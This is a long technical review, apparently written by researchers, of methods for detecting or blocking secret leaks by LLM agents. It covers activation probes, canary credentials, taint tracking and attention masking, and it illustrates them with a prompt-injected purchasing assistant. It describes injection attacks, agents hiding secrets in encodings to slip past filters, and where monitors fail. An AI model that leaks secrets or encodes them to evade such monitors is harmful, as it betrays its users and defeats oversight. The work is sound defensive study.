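Even when the assistant reads an injection and then emails Brandt, the alarm doesn't show whether the email contains the ceiling, because the probe takes its reading before the assistant has written anything. The application would still need to track whether the assistant had read the contract and whether Brandt was allowed to see its contents, which FIDES records in its confidentiality labels. A probe could replace those labels only if it had learned to detect when the assistant was sending the secret.

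## Do hidden states show that an agent is about to disclose a secret?

To work as a confidentiality label, a probe would have to flag when the purchasing assistant is about to tell Brandt the price ceiling, but not when it is about to send Brandt an ordinary request for a quote. So far, researchers have built probes that detect related things: requests for passwords, secrets hidden in code, questions that break a privacy rule, and tool calls that serve an attacker.

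A related line of work concerns system prompts, which many companies keep secret. In *I've Decided to Leak*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked in models' hidden states for an intention to reveal them. According to *The Model's Tell* (2026), their method can predict the risk of a leak before the model writes anything. A system prompt is easier to guard than the ceiling, because no recipient is supposed to get it. The legal department may see the ceiling, but Brandt may not.

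### Where to read

A monitor usually can't detect a coming leak from the hidden states of the secret's own tokens, such as those that spell out "4.2 million". In the models that run agents, each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, a restriction called causal masking. Suppose the assistant reads the contract and then Brandt's page, which contains a planted request for the budget. The hidden states at "4.2 million" are the same as they would have been with a harmless page, because the page comes later. If the assistant had read the page first, those states could reflect the request, but a monitor can't rely on that order.

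Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, make this point about passwords and other credentials. They read the hidden states at the last token of the prompt and at the position where the model is about to start its answer, both of which come after the credential and the request. The paper's workshop abstract instead describes monitoring activations "at credential positions", which would miss any request that arrives after the credential.

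The two versions also differ in other ways, and the paper's figures are safer to use. The abstract reports a false-positive rate of 0.5% for the complete system and claims that it beats every alternative, while the paper reports 1.8% and makes no such claim. The abstract also counts 2,439 attack attempts, but the paper's figures come from a smaller set that excludes the probe's training examples.

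Another limit of reading the hidden state before the answer begins is that the probe's score can at best estimate how likely a leak is, because models usually choose their words partly at random. From the same context, the assistant might include the ceiling in three emails out of ten, but the hidden state before the first word and the probe's score would be the same all ten times. A monitor that keeps reading while the model writes can do better, and it can still stop the email, because the application doesn't run the tool until the call is complete.

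### Distance from ordinary prompts

Chauhan and Revankar's probe, CIFT, measures how unusual the model's hidden state is. The researchers first ran 500 harmless prompts and recorded the average $\mu_i$ and variance $s_i^2$ of each number in the hidden state. For a new prompt with hidden state $z$, the distance at one layer is

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{(z_i - \mu_i)^2}{s_i^2 + \lambda}}$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, with averages of 1 and 2 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. A new state of (2.5, 6) is three standard deviations from the first average and four from the second, so its distance is $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$, ignoring $\lambda$.

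CIFT calculates this distance in each layer in the last quarter of the model, and a small neural network turns the distances into a score. The distances don't show which direction the state moved, so a request for a password and an unfamiliar but harmless task could get the same score if both were equally far from the average.

On Qwen-7B, a small open model, CIFT reached an AUROC of 0.998 with a false-positive rate of 1.5%. In a second test, on a mixture of public attack prompts, it detected 88% of the attacks at the same false-positive rate. An AUROC and a detection rate don't have to match, but the first test also reports an F1 of 0.990. Even with no false alarms at all, that requires a recall of at least

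$$R = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1} = \frac{0.990}{1.010} \approx 0.98$$

CIFT therefore missed at most 2% of attacks in the first test and 12% in the second. Chauhan and Revankar describe the results as controlled laboratory estimates. They say such a high AUROC is plausible only because they knew where the credentials were and chose the reading positions accordingly.

They also compared CIFT with detectors that read the model's output. In the first test, searching for the exact credential scored 0.73, and comparing meanings scored 0.90. The output detectors did worse when the model encoded the secret, while CIFT's performance stayed steady. But the comparison favours CIFT, because the hidden states it reads also reflect the attacker's request, which the output detectors did not receive.

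CIFT learned to separate prompts that seek a credential from prompts that don't, so it would correctly flag a credential request even if the model was about to refuse it. It may also miss leaks through tool arguments, such as the purchasing assistant's email to Brandt. These leaks matter most for agents, but the tests covered secrets in the model's written answers, and Chauhan and Revankar call credentials in structured tool arguments a "severe structural blind spot".

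### Planted credentials

Chauhan and Revankar's system also plants canary credentials, which are fake passwords or keys that nobody has a reason to use. If one appears in the model's output, something has leaked. The system generates the canaries with a statistical model of the characters in real credentials, so that their format doesn't reveal that they are fake.

Suppose the context contains $m$ real credentials and $k$ canaries, and a thief takes one at random. If the text scanner misses a leaked canary with probability $\beta$, the chance of detection is

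$$\frac{k}{m+k}\,(1-\beta)$$

With two real credentials, six canaries and a miss rate of 1%, this is $0.75 \times 0.99$, or about 74%. Raising it to 95% would take 48 canaries.

The formula fails if anything in the context shows which credential is real. The prototype keeps a separate store of real credentials for the tools to use, so the model doesn't need to know which ones are real. The manufacturer couldn't do the same with its price ceiling. If the contract listed one real ceiling and six false ones, the assistant would have to know the real one to choose suitable suppliers. If it then told Brandt the limit in order to be helpful, it would disclose the real one.

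In the mixed test, a canary scanner alone detected 30% of attacks. The version of the system without hidden states detected 71%, and adding CIFT raised this to 94%.

### A running total

A secret can also leak slowly, for example one character per answer. NIMBUS, the last part of the system, estimates how much each answer reveals and adds up the estimates over the conversation. A trained network compares the answer with the real secret context and 16 false ones. If it gives the real one a probability of $p$, the answer's score in bits is

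$$\log_2(17p)$$

If an answer reveals nothing, each context has the same probability, $1/17$, and the answer scores 0. If $p$ is 0.5, the score is about 3.1, and the maximum is about 4.1. In the main test, NIMBUS blocked a conversation when its total reached 10 bits, so it could not block one before the third answer. The total is a learned estimate, and the actual leak may be larger.

Chauhan and Revankar tested NIMBUS on 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight attempts to leak a little of the secret. NIMBUS detected 90% of the conversations. Llama Guard, a safety classifier that judged each turn separately, detected 12%, and the canaries detected 6%. NIMBUS missed conversations in which the leaks came early and the conversation ended before the total reached the limit.

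With only 50 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 78% to 97%. All 50 contained leaks, so the test didn't measure how often NIMBUS would interrupt an honest conversation. NIMBUS would also do little to protect the price ceiling, which can leak in a single email.

### Secrets in code

An agent can hide a secret from a text filter by encoding it, for instance in the first letters of successive sentences. Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, trained a probe to detect the model doing this. They used pairs of prompts. One asked the model to answer an ordinary question, and the other asked it to encode a piece of text and attach it as well. For each of nine encodings, they subtracted the average hidden state for the ordinary prompts from the average for the encoding prompts:

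$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{encoding}} - \bar{h}_{\text{ordinary}}$$

The nine directions had cosine similarities of 0.32 to 0.64 (0 means unrelated, 1 means identical). The researchers concluded that models use partly the same computation for all nine encodings. When they trained a probe on eight encodings and tested it on the ninth, its average AUROC ranged from 0.975 to 1.000 across eight open models. The lowest individual result was 0.762, when Mistral-7B hid the secret in a paraphrased story.

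There is also some evidence that Qwen-7B uses this direction. Subtracting it from the model's hidden states during generation reduced successful encodings from ten out of ten to seven out of ten, and the answers to six harmless prompts stayed coherent.

The table compares the probe with text detectors on encodings that were absent from the training data.

| Detector (Qwen-7B) | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
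| Perplexity of the answer | 0.518 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.818 |
| Fine-tuned text classifier | 0.846 |
| Probe on Qwen-7B reading the finished answer | 0.903 |
| MIRAGE's probe | 0.997 |

The workshop abstract of *MIRAGE* reports a much larger gap, but it compares scores from different tests. The complete monitor scored 0.918 on agent tasks, while the 0.518 for "output-only detection" comes from another test and is the score for perplexity, one of the weakest text methods. In a test on realistic injections, where perplexity also scored 0.518, simply measuring the share of digits in the answer scored 0.874, compared with 0.969 for the probe.

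The prompt may explain the gap between 0.903 and 0.997. Qwen-7B read only the finished answer, while the hidden states recorded during generation also reflected the instruction to encode something. This is a simpler explanation than that of Revankar and colleagues, who attribute the gap to something that happens only while the model is generating text. That is unlikely, because a transformer computes the same hidden states for a given sequence whether it is writing or reading it. Testing whether hidden states have an advantage would require giving the text detectors the prompt too.

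The probe also raises false alarms on harmless tasks that involve encoding, at a rate that varies widely by model. In a test of 46 such tasks, including explaining Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits), the rate was 100% for Phi-3.5 and 18.8% for Mistral-7B, but 0% for Qwen-7B. The probe on Phi-3.5 had scored a perfect 1.000 on the unseen encodings, but the harmless examples in that test were ordinary answers. Adding 200 harmless explanations to the data used to set the probe's threshold reduced the false-alarm rate on Mistral-7B to below 5%.

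Even the 0% for Qwen-7B needs some caution. None of the 46 tasks scored above 0.264, which is below the threshold of 0.307. But five harmless explanations of encodings averaged 0.72 in another of the paper's tests, which used the same threshold.

### The sign flip

MIRAGE takes a second reading at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Revankar and colleagues say this reading is positive if the model is about to encode the secret itself and negative if it is about to use a tool to do so, such as a program that runs Python. As evidence, they report averages of 0.62 and 0.11.

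The paper's appendix gives average scores of 0.62 for harmless scenarios and 0.11 for attacks. Both are positive on the paper's scale of 0 to 1. Even if scores below 0.5 counted as negative, the comparison would still be between the wrong groups.

The 0.11 covers every attack, including those in which the model did the encoding. The appendix reports that an attack scored above a harmless scenario in 316 pairs. With 81 attacks and 45 harmless scenarios there are 3,645 pairs, and

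$$1 - \frac{316}{3645} \approx 0.913$$

This matches the AUROC reported for the second reading, so the calculation must have used all 81 attacks. The model itself encoded the secret in 31 of them. If those 31 had averaged 0.62, the average for all 81 would have been at least $31 \times 0.62 / 81 \approx 0.24$, more than twice the reported figure. The reading separates attacks from harmless requests in this test, but the averages are no evidence that it separates encoding from using a tool.

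A control experiment in the same paper shows that a probe can get a perfect score for the wrong reason. On 40 prompts, half of them malicious, probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 at every layer, including the embedding layer, where a token's vector depends only on which token it is. The malicious prompts ended in 13 different tokens and the harmless ones in five others, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the last token. When the researchers ended every prompt with the same sentence, the embedding layer's AUROC fell to 0.500.

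The later layers still averaged 0.999, or 0.977 when the harmless prompts also contained credentials. These layers combine information from the whole prompt, so they could still reflect what the prompt asked for. All 40 prompts called for a tool, so this test didn't compare encoding with using a tool either.

Combining the two readings gave the headline AUROC of 0.918 on 126 scenarios with a Qwen-7B agent. The first reading alone scored 0.677 and the second 0.913, so adding the first to the second barely helped. The agent refused 27 of the 81 attacks, and the two readings together caught 50 of the other 54. The second reading alone flagged about 10% of the harmless scenarios at its chosen threshold.

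However, an agent can leak a secret without encoding it. In the accidental leaks from PixelLeak and Cyberhaven's test, agents published screenshots, files and facts openly. If the purchasing assistant wrote "our limit is 4.2 million euros", MIRAGE's first reading would have no hidden encoding to detect.

### Questions that break a privacy rule

In *NEUROFILTER*, Das and Fioretto (2026) trained probes to detect when somebody is trying to get information they shouldn't have. In their main scenario, an AI agent with access to a patient's records talks to an insurance agent. The AI agent is allowed to disclose the patient's name, current conditions and most recent hospital visit, but not the rest of the medical history. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of each incoming message, before the AI agent replies.

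For single messages, the probes were close to 100% accurate in all but the first few layers of three models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. The harmless messages resembled the malicious ones in style but asked for permitted facts, so this test was harder than telling attacks from ordinary conversation.

The data, however, contained only 80 different messages, half of them malicious, each paired with 200 patient profiles to make 16,000 examples. Das and Fioretto made sure no pair appeared in both the training and test data, but the same message could appear in both with different patients, so the probe may have learned to recognise those 80 messages.

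To detect someone who works towards a secret over several turns, NeuroFilter tracks how the hidden state changes. If $a_k$ is the hidden state after turn $k$, the change during that turn is $a_k - a_{k-1}$. A second probe, trained on these changes, has weights $w$. The total after $t$ turns is

$$C_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} w \cdot (a_k - a_{k-1}) = w \cdot (a_t - a_0)$$

The intermediate states cancel out, so the total depends only on the first and current states. If $w \cdot a_k$ went from 0.1 to 0.3, back to 0.2 and then to 0.9, the total would be 0.8, the same as for a single jump from 0.1 to 0.9. The total can rise gradually even if no single message looks malicious. It can also fall again if the conversation moves on to a harmless subject, even though the other person still has the secret, so it isn't a record of everything the agent has disclosed.

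Das and Fioretto used 80 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, half for training and half for testing. On all three models, NeuroFilter flagged every malicious conversation in the test data within three turns. With one model, it also flagged 10% of harmless conversations at the second turn. On a harder benchmark that split forbidden requests into parts that each looked innocent, its accuracy passed 80% after three turns. Those requests were for things like hate speech and criminal advice, so this result is weak evidence about private data.

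In another test, the agent had instructions to shift every letter of its reply by three places, which would defeat a simple filter on the reply. NeuroFilter's single-message probes still worked in all but the earliest layers, though with slightly less confidence. This is expected, because they read the hidden states before the agent writes the reply. The probes are therefore useful against encoded leaks, but they classify only the question.

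A probe for one privacy rule may not work for another. Das and Fioretto compared the direction for the insurance scenario with the direction for a scheduling scenario, in which the agent had to keep a person's busy times private, and found them almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) likewise finds that no single direction captures whether a disclosure is appropriate, and treats the recipient, the type of information and the conditions of sharing as separate directions. The manufacturer would probably need to train a probe for its own rules and check that it accounts for who receives the email. The insurance scenario can't test whether a probe accounts for the recipient, because the recipient is always an insurance agent.

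NeuroFilter could catch a supplier who tried to coax the purchasing assistant into revealing the ceiling. It would have no improper question to detect if the assistant volunteered the ceiling.

### Predicting what the agent will do

A probe that separates attacks from harmless prompts may be detecting the attack, or that the agent is about to comply with it. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, tested these two possibilities separately on AgentDojo's office tasks, using data from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. In 40 cases there was no attack, in 99 the model ignored the attack, and in 141 it called a tool that served the attacker, such as one that sends an email or deletes a file.

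Sinha first trained a probe to separate the 141 unsafe cases from all the others. The probe flagged all 141 before the tool call, but it also flagged all 99 cases in which the model ignored the attack and 18 of the 40 cases without an attack. Among the attacked cases, its AUROC for predicting whether the model would comply was only 0.672.

Training only on attacked cases worked much better, raising the best probe's AUROC to 0.853. Similar probes on two other models reached 0.896 and 0.912, so hidden states contain information about what an agent is about to do. However, a classifier that counted words and word pairs in the same visible text did about as well as the best probe, scoring 0.855. When Sinha split the data so that no user task appeared in both the training and test sets, the probe scored 0.795 and the text classifier 0.780.

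This comparison is fairer than those for CIFT and MIRAGE because the text classifier received the whole visible context. Here, the text was about as useful as the hidden states. The best probe also transferred poorly to four other attack templates, scoring 0.572, while the text classifier scored 0.794 and a simpler probe scored 0.756.

Sinha also gave the model the same text and asked how likely it was to comply, but its answers were less useful, with an AUROC of 0.615.

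Sinha's results also suggest that training on the wrong comparison could explain some failures in other studies. Sinha recounts that Fomin and colleagues found a direction that perfectly separated their constructed examples but didn't fire in any of 342 cases where the model went on to act unsafely. Sinha didn't rerun their data to test this explanation.

Predicting an unsafe call is still different from predicting a disclosure. Sinha counted a case as unsafe if the model called one of the attacker's tools, whatever arguments it used. Those labels don't cover an email to Brandt that includes the ceiling, because the purchasing assistant is supposed to email Brandt and only the contents would be wrong.

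### An honest email also uses the contract

The evidence for a confidentiality signal is weaker than the many high scores suggest. Chauhan and Revankar are also the first two authors of MIRAGE, which appeared at the same workshop as their other paper, so neither paper is an independent check on the other. Sinha's work is independent of the other studies, but it uses a single benchmark. CIFT, MIRAGE and Sinha's probes were all tested on open models with at most 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the models that run today's best agents. The largest model tested with NeuroFilter had 70 billion parameters. Most of the secrets, conversations and attacks were synthetic.

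The purchasing assistant is a harder case than any of these tests. It needs the contract to write an honest email, because the contract specifies the pump housings. So just before it writes, its hidden state probably contains information from the contract, whether or not the email will mention the ceiling.

| What the assistant sends | Uses the contract? | Improper disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| A request to Brandt that describes the parts | Yes | No |
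| The same request, with the ceiling added | Yes | Yes |
| A summary for the legal department that includes the ceiling | Yes | No |
| Identical requests to Adler and Brandt, but none to Corvo | Yes | Yes, through the choice of suppliers |

A probe that detected use of the contract would flag every row. CIFT's approach works better for passwords, because there is rarely a legitimate reason to put one in a message. Any sign that the model is about to do so is therefore suspicious.

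To learn to distinguish the first two rows, a probe would need matched examples, such as pairs of emails to the same supplier about the same parts, only one of which reveals the ceiling. To learn to distinguish the second row from the third, it would also need examples of the same fact going to different recipients. NeuroFilter's data comes closest to the first kind because it contrasts permitted and forbidden facts about the same patient, but its labels apply to the questions people ask, not to what the agent discloses.

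More training data wouldn't solve the problem in the last row, because each email is identical to an honest one. At best, a probe could detect that the ceiling influenced the assistant's choice of suppliers, but the employee asked the assistant to use it that way.

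## Can labels be carried through the model itself?

A probe estimates what a model is doing from its hidden state, whereas a taint tracker copies labels through each operation of a program. A language model is also a program that multiplies and adds numbers in a known order, so in principle a tracker could carry the contract's label from the tokens of "4.2 million" through every layer to the tokens of an email.

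### Copying labels through every layer

Researchers have carried labels through a model for a narrower problem. Companies that run models often process several customers' requests together in a batch, and no request should affect the answer to another. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes a way to check this by labeling each number in the computation with the lowest- and highest-numbered requests that influenced it. Each operation combines the labels of its inputs. If both parts of a label are 3, only request 3 influenced the number, but if they are 1 and 3, requests have mixed, which is always a fault.

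Within a single request, attention builds each token's new hidden state partly from the states of earlier tokens, and it assigns a weight above zero to every token it can access. Once the contract is in the context, its label therefore spreads to all later tokens, usually in the first layer. The tracker would do far more work than FIDES, which labels the whole context, and reach the same result.

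The open-source project *Isotope* labels text as trusted or untrusted and blocks a risky tool call if untrusted text influenced the choice of tool. In the project's tests on 26 tasks with a small Qwen model, yes-or-no labels stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 20% of the harmless tasks.

The project then replaced the labels with shares. If $u_t$ is the untrusted share of token $t$'s hidden state, its share after the next layer is

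$$u_t' = (1-\alpha)\,u_t + \alpha \sum_j w_{tj}\,u_j$$

Here $w_{tj}$ is token $t$'s adjusted attention weight on token $j$, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the new state that comes from attention. If $\alpha$ is 0.19, the median the project measured, and half of a trusted token's attention goes to a malicious web page, the token's untrusted share rises from 0 to 0.095.

With shares instead of labels, no attack succeeded and the agent completed 90% of the harmless tasks. But only seven of the 16 attacks worked even without a defence, and the project chose its thresholds on seven of the same 26 tasks, so the results demonstrate the method but don't reliably estimate how well it works. The method also wouldn't protect secrets as it stands, because it is designed to let untrusted text into the body of an email.

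### Present, influential or recoverable

A claim that an email "depends on" the price ceiling could mean that the model's hidden state contains the ceiling, that the ceiling influences the email, or that someone could recover the ceiling from the email.

Information in a model's prompt is almost always present in its hidden states. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that different prompts almost always produce different hidden states. Billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts that gave the same state, and the paper's algorithm, SIPIT, rebuilt the exact input text from the hidden states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that recovery therefore has a single correct answer, and the difficulty is computing it efficiently. A detector that checked only whether the ceiling was present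 would raise an alarm whenever the contract was in the context, even if the assistant was ordering office chairs.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof from hidden states to the probabilities that a model gives to each possible next token. Changing the ceiling from 4.2 to 4.3 million would therefore almost certainly change those probabilities, if only slightly. The proofs assume the model's numbers are exact, but computers round them, so the smallest differences can disappear in practice.

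Recovering the ceiling from an email is much harder, because Brandt sees only the words the model chose, not their probabilities. Suppose the probability that the model opens with "Dear" is 0.500 under one ceiling and 0.501 under another, and nothing else differs. One email then reveals less than a millionth of a bit about which ceiling applies. Brandt would need about four million emails to guess correctly 98% of the time, unless an email stated the ceiling outright.

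*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses five grades to describe how much of an input survives in a model's output. The examples in this table apply those grades to the ceiling.

| Grade | What survives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | The exact words | "Our limit is 4.2 million euros" |
| Semantic | The meaning | "We can't pay more than €4,200,000" |
| Compressed | The main point, with less detail | "We have a little over four million" |
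| Signal | A decision, score or category | "Adler's price is acceptable" |
| Blocked | No visible trace | A request that mentions only the parts |

Xu and colleagues collected 8,119 pairs of inputs and outputs from real programs that call language models. Three models graded each pair, and they found that 7% of the inputs were fully blocked. The researchers then used the grades to predict whether text controlled by an attacker could pass through a model and reach a dangerous command. Treating every output as tainted gave 243 false alarms in 353 cases. The scores for the best version with grades imply 39 false alarms and 7 misses among 110 real flows. (The paper's error analysis instead counts 17 of each, which doesn't match any of its reported scores.)

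These grades describe text a model has already written, so they can't guarantee what it will write next. In the same test, 4 of the 30 inputs the graders had marked as ignored could reach the dangerous command. The grades would also miss the choice of suppliers, because a grader who read the emails would mark the ceiling as blocked.

### What attention weights show

Since influence is almost never exactly zero, a useful tracker has to measure how large it is. Attention weights are an obvious measure to try, because tokens in a standard transformer exchange information through attention. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026), for example, uses them to find the instruction that led an agent to act.

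But a large attention weight can have a small effect, because attention multiplies each weight by a value vector, which holds what the earlier token contributes. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds only 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 adds 0.5. In *Isotope*'s measurements, the first token received an average of 40% of the attention in each layer, although its value vector was only 0.28 times the typical length. *Isotope* also tried attention rollout, a standard method that ignores the lengths of value vectors, and measured almost no influence from untrusted input, even for attacks that had succeeded.

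A token with a small attention weight can also have a large effect, because information can pass through other tokens. *Hasse Diagrams for Attention* (2026) models these routes as a graph across all the layers. For example, a token after the contract might attend to the ceiling in one layer, and a token in the email might attend to that token in the next. The email token could then depend on the ceiling without attending to the contract directly.

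### Two dependency screeners

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses estimates of influence to decide which text an agent may see. It divides the conversation into labelled regions. Before each step, a screener picks the regions that the step needs, and the system joins their labels into one. The system then hides every region whose label isn't covered by the joined label, and the model writes its tool call from what remains. If the joined label breaks the tool's rule, the system asks the user.

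A mistaken estimate can't put hidden text into the tool call, just as it can't in Siddiqui and colleagues' method of rewriting an answer from fewer documents. A mistake usually results in a missing fact or an unnecessary question.

One screener is a judge, a language model that reads the conversation and lists the relevant regions. The other uses attention. The agent first drafts its next message, and a smaller open model reads the conversation and the draft. The influence of input token $i$ on an output token is approximately

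$$A_i \approx \sum_{l,h} \left| a_{l,h,i} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_{l,h,i}} \right|$$

where $a_{l,h,i}$ is the attention weight in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the model predicts the output. Multiplying by the gradient gives more importance to weights that affect the prediction. A small neural network then uses the scores to decide whether each region matters. It was right in 81% of test examples.

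Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 tasks involving private data, such as booking a flight with a stored credit card. The table converts their error rates into numbers of tasks.

| Method | Asked the user unnecessarily | Failed to ask when needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hide all private data | 0 | 19 |
| Ask every time | 11 | 0 |
| Judge | 3 | 4 |
| Attention | 6 | 4 |

Both screeners struck a better balance than the two simple rules, but the attention screener was poor at identifying which private categories were flowing into a call. It found the exact set in 57.3% of tool calls, compared with 70.0% for the judge and 56.7% for assuming that every secret flowed into every call.

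On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, both screeners stopped every attack that broke the researchers' policy. When there was no attack, task completion fell by 10% with the judge screener and 7.4% with the attention screener. Both roughly doubled the time and cost of the banking tasks.

RTBAS would help the purchasing assistant with tasks that don't need the contract, since it could hide the contract and let the assistant work freely. But an honest request to Brandt needs the contract's description of the parts. If the ceiling has the same label as that description, it stays visible too, and the user has to approve the honest email as well as one that leaks the ceiling.

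### Nudging the input

*GIF*, short for geometric information flow (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues at Columbia University, 2026), measures influence without relying on attention weights. The researchers ask how much the next output token would reveal about a little random noise added to the embeddings of a stretch of the prompt. Embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model.

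For small nudges, calculus gives an approximate answer. Let $J$ describe how the hidden state at the output position responds when the embeddings move. Let $W$ turn that state into a score for each possible next token, and let $p$ be the resulting probabilities. Then

$$M = J^\top W^\top F\, W J, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top$$

The matrix $F$ converts changes in the scores into changes in the probabilities, and $M$ describes how strongly the output responds to a nudge in each direction. If the noise has variance $\tau$, the measure is

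$$\mathrm{GIF} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det(I + \tau M) \;\le\; \tfrac{\tau}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(M)$$

The trace $\mathrm{tr}(M)$ is the sum of the responses in all directions, and Štorek and colleagues call it the influence. Suppose the output responds in only two directions, with strengths 3 and 1, and $\tau$ is 0.1. GIF is then $\frac{1}{2}(\ln 1.3 + \ln 1.1) \approx 0.18$ nats, or about 0.26 bits. The simpler bound gives $0.05 \times 4 = 0.20$ nats, or 0.29 bits.

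The researchers proved that this measure is "locally sound". If $I$ is the true information that the next token reveals about the noise, then

$$I \le \mathrm{GIF} + o(\tau)$$

where the error $o(\tau)$ shrinks faster than $\tau$ as the noise gets smaller. The proof, which they checked in Lean, assumes that the hidden state responds almost linearly to small nudges, with an error at most proportional to the square of the nudge's size.

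Replacing "4.2" with "4.7" swaps one token for another, which the theorem doesn't cover. This matters most when the model is confident. Suppose it is copying the ceiling and gives "4.2" a probability of 0.9999. The corresponding entry in $F$ is $0.9999 \times 0.0001$, or about 0.0001, so a small nudge may barely change the output and GIF can be close to zero. Yet a different figure in the contract would produce a different figure in the email. A company therefore can't read the score as the number of bits an email reveals about the ceiling.

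Štorek and colleagues mostly use the scores to rank input tokens by their influence on a given output token. Ranking reduces this problem, because the model's confidence lowers all the scores for that output token together.

In one of their examples, an agent turns private notes into a public Reddit comment that names a neighbour but leaves out a home address. GIF assigns the address zero influence, while attention in the last layer assigns it 9%. The researchers describe GIF's score as certifying zero flow, but it means only that small changes have no first-order effect. If different prompts almost always give different output distributions, changing the address would almost certainly alter the model's probabilities a little.

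### What GIF adds to attention

Štorek and colleagues tested GIF on runs by six open models. For each tool call, they counted how many of the 50 most influential tokens were annotated in the benchmark as private or as coming from an injected instruction. If GIF works well, this count should be higher in runs that broke the rules. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Measure | AgentDojo (injections) | MSB (injections) | AgentDAM (private data) |
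|---|---|---|---|
| RTBAS-style attention | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Simple gradient | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| GIF | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

Attention was only slightly better than guessing on private data. This is evidence against using attention to measure influence, but not against RTBAS as a whole, because the researchers tested their own version of the attention method without the step that hides text. GIF's advantage comes almost entirely from using gradients, because the simple gradient method, which measures each input token's effect on the score of the chosen output token, did nearly as well without the theory.

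GIF was also less accurate on private data than on injections. A private fact can legitimately influence a tool call, as when a user asks an agent to send it. The researchers therefore gave a language model the one to three most influential stretches of text and had it judge whether the call broke the rules. The model did about as well as when it read the whole run, or better. With one stretch, it used 63% to 73% fewer tokens on the injection benchmarks and about 20% fewer on AgentDAM, where the runs were already short.

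Calculating the influence exactly would take thousands of backward passes through the model for each output token (2,880 for GPT-OSS-120B, for example), so Štorek and colleagues estimate it from a few random directions instead. In a test on 150 output tokens, even the estimate that took the least computation ranked the input tokens much as the exact calculation did, with a correlation of 0.957. Ranking tokens with GIF cost an average of $15.98 for each model's sample of runs, compared with $147.90 for asking GPT-5.5 to rank them.

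The scores don't have to come from the model that runs the agent. Analysing GPT-OSS-120B's runs with a Qwen model 200 times smaller changed the F1 of the final judgments by at most 0.7 percentage points. This makes GIF practical for a company that rents a closed model. The result also suggests that the ranking mostly reflects relationships between pieces of text that any competent model would pick up. The theorem would then apply to the small model's computation, not to that of the model that wrote the email.

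GIF could in principle examine a decision that doesn't appear in a log of tool calls. The purchasing assistant never emails Corvo, but at some point it generates a token that ends its work instead of starting a third email. GIF could measure the ceiling's influence on that token, but the score would probably be high even when the assistant was doing its job.

### Cutting the path

A company can guarantee that a secret has no influence by preventing the rest of the model's computation from using it. *What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a "span veto" that does this. The system marks a span of text and prevents tokens outside it from attending to tokens inside it, in every layer and attention head.

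The proof works layer by layer. At the start, the hidden states outside the marked stretch come only from their own tokens, so they don't depend on the marked text. Each later layer computes the outside states only from outside states in the layer before, so they remain independent of it. This also rules out indirect paths. If only the email's tokens were blocked from attending to the contract, information from the contract could still reach them through other tokens that had attended to it.

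Russinovich tested the veto on ten models with 0.5 to 120 billion parameters. Replacing the marked text with other text of the same length left every activation outside it bit-for-bit identical. A model answered all eight questions about facts in the marked text without the veto, and none with it.

This is noninterference, a stronger guarantee than the explicit secrecy that Costa and colleagues proved for FIDES. If the system masks the ceiling throughout a run, neither the wording of the emails nor the choice of suppliers can depend on it. The guarantee has several conditions:

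- The length and position of the marked text must stay fixed. A longer figure might take more tokens, so the system has to pad the text if its length could reveal something.
- The system can't reuse saved computations from a time when the text was visible. For the same reason, it would have to mask any note about the ceiling that the assistant had written earlier.
- Some models have recurrent layers, which pass information along without attention. The system must recompute their state as if the marked text were absent.
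- The markers must be hard to forge. Otherwise, text planted inside a marked stretch could close it early and escape the mask.

Gupta (2025), in *Can AI Keep a Secret?*, tried to build masks automatically from trust labels. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, no attack succeeded in two sets totalling 346 prompts. The model's answers to harmless tasks matched the originals on 93.1% of tokens, but response time rose from 4.4 to 9.2 seconds. These results are hard to interpret because the paper's mask contradicts its theorem. Under the theorem, less trusted text can't influence more trusted text, but the mask as printed stops less trusted tokens from attending to more trusted ones. It would allow the tokens of a user's request to attend to an earlier web page.

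The main drawback of masking is that the model can't use the hidden text. If the manufacturer masked only the ceiling, the assistant could still request quotes for the pump housings, but, as with redaction, it couldn't tell which suppliers were within the ceiling.

Russinovich acknowledges that deleting the ceiling before the contract reaches the model would provide the same protection more simply. Masking is more useful when people need the complete document, or when different requests are allowed to use different parts of it. For example, a law firm could give all its lawyers one assistant and hide each client's files from work on other cases. Russinovich proposes this use but didn't test how much useful work an agent could still do under such masks.

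## What can an activation signal guarantee?

A vendor could use the word "guarantee" for two different kinds of claim. If the manufacturer masks the price ceiling throughout a run, nothing the purchasing assistant sends can depend on it, whatever a supplier puts on its web page. A probe that catches 95% of leaks in a test provides only a measured detection rate, and the assistant may still email Brandt the ceiling tomorrow.

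### Every run, the average run and nearby inputs

Masking and the labels in FIDES provide guarantees that hold for every run, including runs on inputs that an attacker designed. Costa and colleagues proved that the FIDES labels can enforce explicit secrecy. These guarantees depend on correct labels, but not on the model's ability to resist an attack.

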